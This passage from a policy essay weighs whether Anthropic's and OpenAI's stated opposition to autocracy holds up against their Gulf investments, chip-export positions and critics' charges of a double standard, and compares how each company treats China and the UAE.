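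AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Silicon Valley companies were exploring moving some of their computing abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were competing for it. If power and sites in the United States become scarce enough, Anthropic will give up far more by refusing to build in the Gulf than it did in 2025.

The strongest evidence that Anthropic's opposition to autocracy extends beyond China came that same month, when it reported that a UAE-linked operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, had misused its AI. The operation ran around 300 fake social media accounts and compiled files on European lawmakers, journalists and United Nations officials (Sergie, 2026, *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood*). No Chinese interest was apparent. MGX had invested in Anthropic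 in May and would buy more shares in its stock market listing, which was two months away. A company guided only by commercial interest would have quietly cut off the operation's access.

A link to the UAE does not prove that its government ordered the operation. The disclosure also did Anthropic little harm in the end. MGX still bought shares in November, and Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that the listing came as a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies. But Anthropic could not have been sure of this in September. The disclosure also partly addresses the worry that having MGX as a shareholder would keep Anthropic from criticising anything connected with the UAE.

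Together with the ownership limits, the episode suggests that Anthropic has different rules for China and the UAE. It excludes Chinese-owned companies whatever they do with Claude, but it accepts Emirati customers and acts when it finds misuse. This depends on detection, so a security agency that uses Claude discreetly may never be noticed.

The timing of Anthropic's statements also fits poorly with the idea that Gulf money changed its views. In a 2024 essay quoted by Kurko, Amodei wanted democracies to set the terms for powerful AI partly "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries". Anthropic left autocracy out of its comment to the Commerce Department in April 2025, three months before Amodei told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. It wrote most about autocracy in 2026, when MGX and the Qatari fund were buying more of the company. If investors had been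 softening its language, Anthropic should have written less about autocracy as their stakes grew. The intended audience of each statement explains the differences better.

### OpenAI's record

| What OpenAI did | Opposition to autocracy | Rivalry with China | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for strict chip controls on China in March 2025 | Fits | Fits | Fits, because it did not offer ChatGPT there |
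| Asked for an end to national caps, and a middle tier only for countries with a record of diversion | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Proposed that governments should not use AI to control their citizens | Fits | No prediction | Little either way, because the proposal cost nothing |
| Took repeated investments from MGX | Conflicts | No prediction | Fits |
| Joined Stargate UAE and sold its models to the Abu Dhabi government | Conflicts | Fits, because it displaces Chinese suppliers | Fits |
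| Reportedly stopped pressing for limits on chip sales to China in 2026, then supported them in November | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |
| Promised in July 2026 not to support mass domestic surveillance for any partner | Fits | No prediction | Conflicts slightly, because it could lose business |

Most of the actions involving the Gulf fit both rivalry with China and commercial interest. OpenAI's plan in March 2025 was to sell American AI to nearly everyone but China. By OpenAI's own account, anything that increased its sales would also reduce Beijing's influence, so its motives are harder to separate than Anthropic's.

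OpenAI asked for looser limits after MGX backed the American Stargate project and before Stargate UAE was announced. This timing suggests that the deals prompted the request, but it shows only that the request suited them. OpenAI had customers all over the world and would have wanted looser limits even without an Emirati partner.

OpenAI's conduct over the chip bills is better evidence for deciding between concern about China and commercial interest. A company worried mainly about China should have pushed hardest for export limits when the president was allowing more chips to go there. OpenAI reportedly went quiet instead, and backed the effort in Congress only once lawmakers of both parties were calling for tougher limits. That best fits commercial interest, or at least political caution, though the evidence that OpenAI went quiet comes from unnamed sources.

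ChatGPT was unavailable in China in September 2025, but Anthropic went further by excluding Chinese-owned subsidiaries in other countries. OpenAI could have given up similar customers if keeping AI from Beijing had been its overriding aim.

Little in OpenAI's record beyond its written principles supports opposition to autocracy as an explanation. The promise on mass surveillance is the most substantial of these principles, because keeping it could one day require OpenAI to refuse a government it depends on. OpenAI has not publicly reported refusing a Gulf government anything, though even one documented refusal would be better evidence than another statement of principle.

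### The charge of a double standard

The sharpest criticism of Anthropic's Gulf money came in June 2026 from Biddle, writing in The Intercept, an American investigative news site. He called Abu Dhabi, which owns part of Anthropic, a repressive dictatorship, and wrote that the company's "double standard on authoritarianism" suggested it was "as calculating and ethically flexible as any of its competitors". A dispute with the Pentagon had by then strengthened Anthropic's reputation for putting values before profit. Anthropic declined to comment.

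Biddle also argued that Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 did not really condemn the uses of AI it described in China, because the United States already used similar technology for intelligence, for war and against ethnic minorities. He added that Anthropic had helped bomb Tehran, and that people there might question whether American supremacy in AI made the world safer. He called the race with China "a weighty cudgel against regulation" for the technology industry.

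The charge of a double standard is largely right about the paper, in which Anthropic wrote that it was concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems" but discussed only China. It is also right about the customer rules, since one of the company's stated reasons for excluding Chinese owners applies equally to Emirati ones. The comparison with competitors is less fair, because OpenAI has accepted money from the same fund and is also helping to set up a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which Anthropic has so far declined to do.

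The remark about using China to avoid regulation also fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. Lehane invoked China in March 2025 when he asked for protection from state AI laws. Amodei asked for more regulation in June 2026, including compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block those that fail. His proposal may still serve Anthropic's interests, because large companies can sometimes bear such rules more easily than small ones.

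Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* had made a related criticism when the memo leaked in 2025. It contrasted Amodei's willingness to enrich "dictators" with the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Nulty's statement about keeping the supply chain in the United States explains why Anthropic would not build in the Gulf, but it does not answer the critics, who were asking about its shareholders.

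### Whether capability separates China from the Gulf

Amodei had set out a stronger defence in his January 2026 essay, five months before Biddle's article. He wrote that he worried about those who have the most access to AI, start with the most political power or have a history of repression. He worried most about China because it combines all three. Other autocracies with large data centres can run leading models but not build better ones.

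On this view, how dangerous a state is depends on both its character and its power. Someone could oppose all autocracies equally in principle and still put almost all their effort into China without applying a double standard, because autocracies differ greatly in power.

The defence is convincing about the danger to other countries. To overpower its rivals with AI, a state would need models near the frontier, the ability to keep improving them, and the industry to turn them into weapons. The UAE mostly depends on foreign companies for its best models, and an American supplier can withhold the next one, whereas China has its own laboratories and factories.

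It works much less well for the danger to a state's own people, because monitoring a small population takes far less computing power than building the best model.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would have the computing power of about 380,000 H100s, or roughly one H100 for every 29 of the UAE's about 11 million residents. China, with 1.4 billion people, would need about 48 million H100s to have as many per person.

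Most of the Abu Dhabi site will presumably serve OpenAI's ordinary customers, many of them abroad, so the figure does not measure the state's capacity for surveillance. But it does show why a country's rank in building AI is a poor guide to what its government could do with AI at home. Amodei suggested that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should perhaps count as a crime against humanity, and he did not limit this to large countries.

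Receiving hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would also make a Gulf state more capable, so its current weakness can't justify unlimited sales. Amodei's advice to be careful with very large data centres allows for this. OpenAI would find it harder to use Gulf states' weakness as a defence, because Stargate UAE is meant to grow to a gigawatt.

Only some of Anthropic's proposals fit the defence. In April 2025 it wanted agreements only for data centres with more than 50,000 chips, which makes sense if the danger grows with computing power. But their terms concerned China, not what the host might do with the chips. The customer limits fit even less well, since Anthropic excludes North Korea, which Amodei says has no significant AI industry. The coalition he proposed in June 2026 comes closest, because he would ask every member to reject AI-powered repression, however small its AI industry.

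### Critics of the focus on China

The capability defence also assumes that building the most powerful AI first matters most. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, written about two weeks after Anthropic's May 2026 paper. He compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and challenges seven of its assumptions.

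Ding mainly argues that countries take a long time to make use of a new technology. Anthropic had written that a government could field a new military AI capability in weeks. Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He also thinks China is worse at spreading technology than Anthropic assumes. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies.

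AI might spread faster than electricity because it can do some of the work needed to adopt it. Ding allows for this, but points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents. Better models can reduce the cleanup fairly quickly, but a ministry or an army may still take years to reorganise, so rapid progress in AI does not by itself refute Ding's argument.

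If Ding is right that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it, the difference between China and the Gulf becomes smaller, because the UAE government plans to adopt AI agents quickly. Ding does not draw this conclusion himself. He is more concerned that Anthropic presents only two futures, one democratic and one authoritarian. He quotes two scholars of internet governance who doubt that Chinese technology makes governments more repressive unless they have already embraced authoritarianism. Their view is reassuring about most democracies but not about the Gulf monarchies, which were already authoritarian.

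*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* proposes judging countries by whether they are aggressive towards others rather than by whether they are autocracies, and argues that the United States does worse than China on that test. It also warns of a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself for defence and the other sees preparation for attack. It likens Amodei's alliance of democracies, which he called an "entente", to the alliances that preceded the First World War.

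Aggression is a reasonable test for deciding whom to fear in a war, but it leaves out the people an autocracy harms at home. Aggression abroad and repression at home are also not always easy to separate. The UAE-linked operation that Anthropic reported in September 2026 targeted a political movement, but it also compiled files on lawmakers in Europe.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that the United States should work with China. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argued that collaboration was the rational response to China's progress. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that cooperation was worth trying, but he was sceptical. He thought only truly convincing evidence of a danger to human civilisation would make two competing superpowers stop, and he urged people who wanted a pause to produce it. Anthropic added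 in its 2026 paper that talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead. Ding counters that tighter chip controls will make cooperation harder.

None of these objections shows that Anthropic is insincere about China, since a company can be mistaken and still mean what it says. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* correctly notes that an arms race would be very profitable for Anthropic, but this does not explain why the company gave up Chinese-owned customers or campaigned against Nvidia's interests.

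Ding also notes that several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic, which he thinks helps to explain why so few experts have criticised its paper. Their presence may also help to explain why Anthropic's proposals to the government so closely resembled the Biden administration's rules. Both focused much more on diversion to China than on how Gulf rulers treat their own people.
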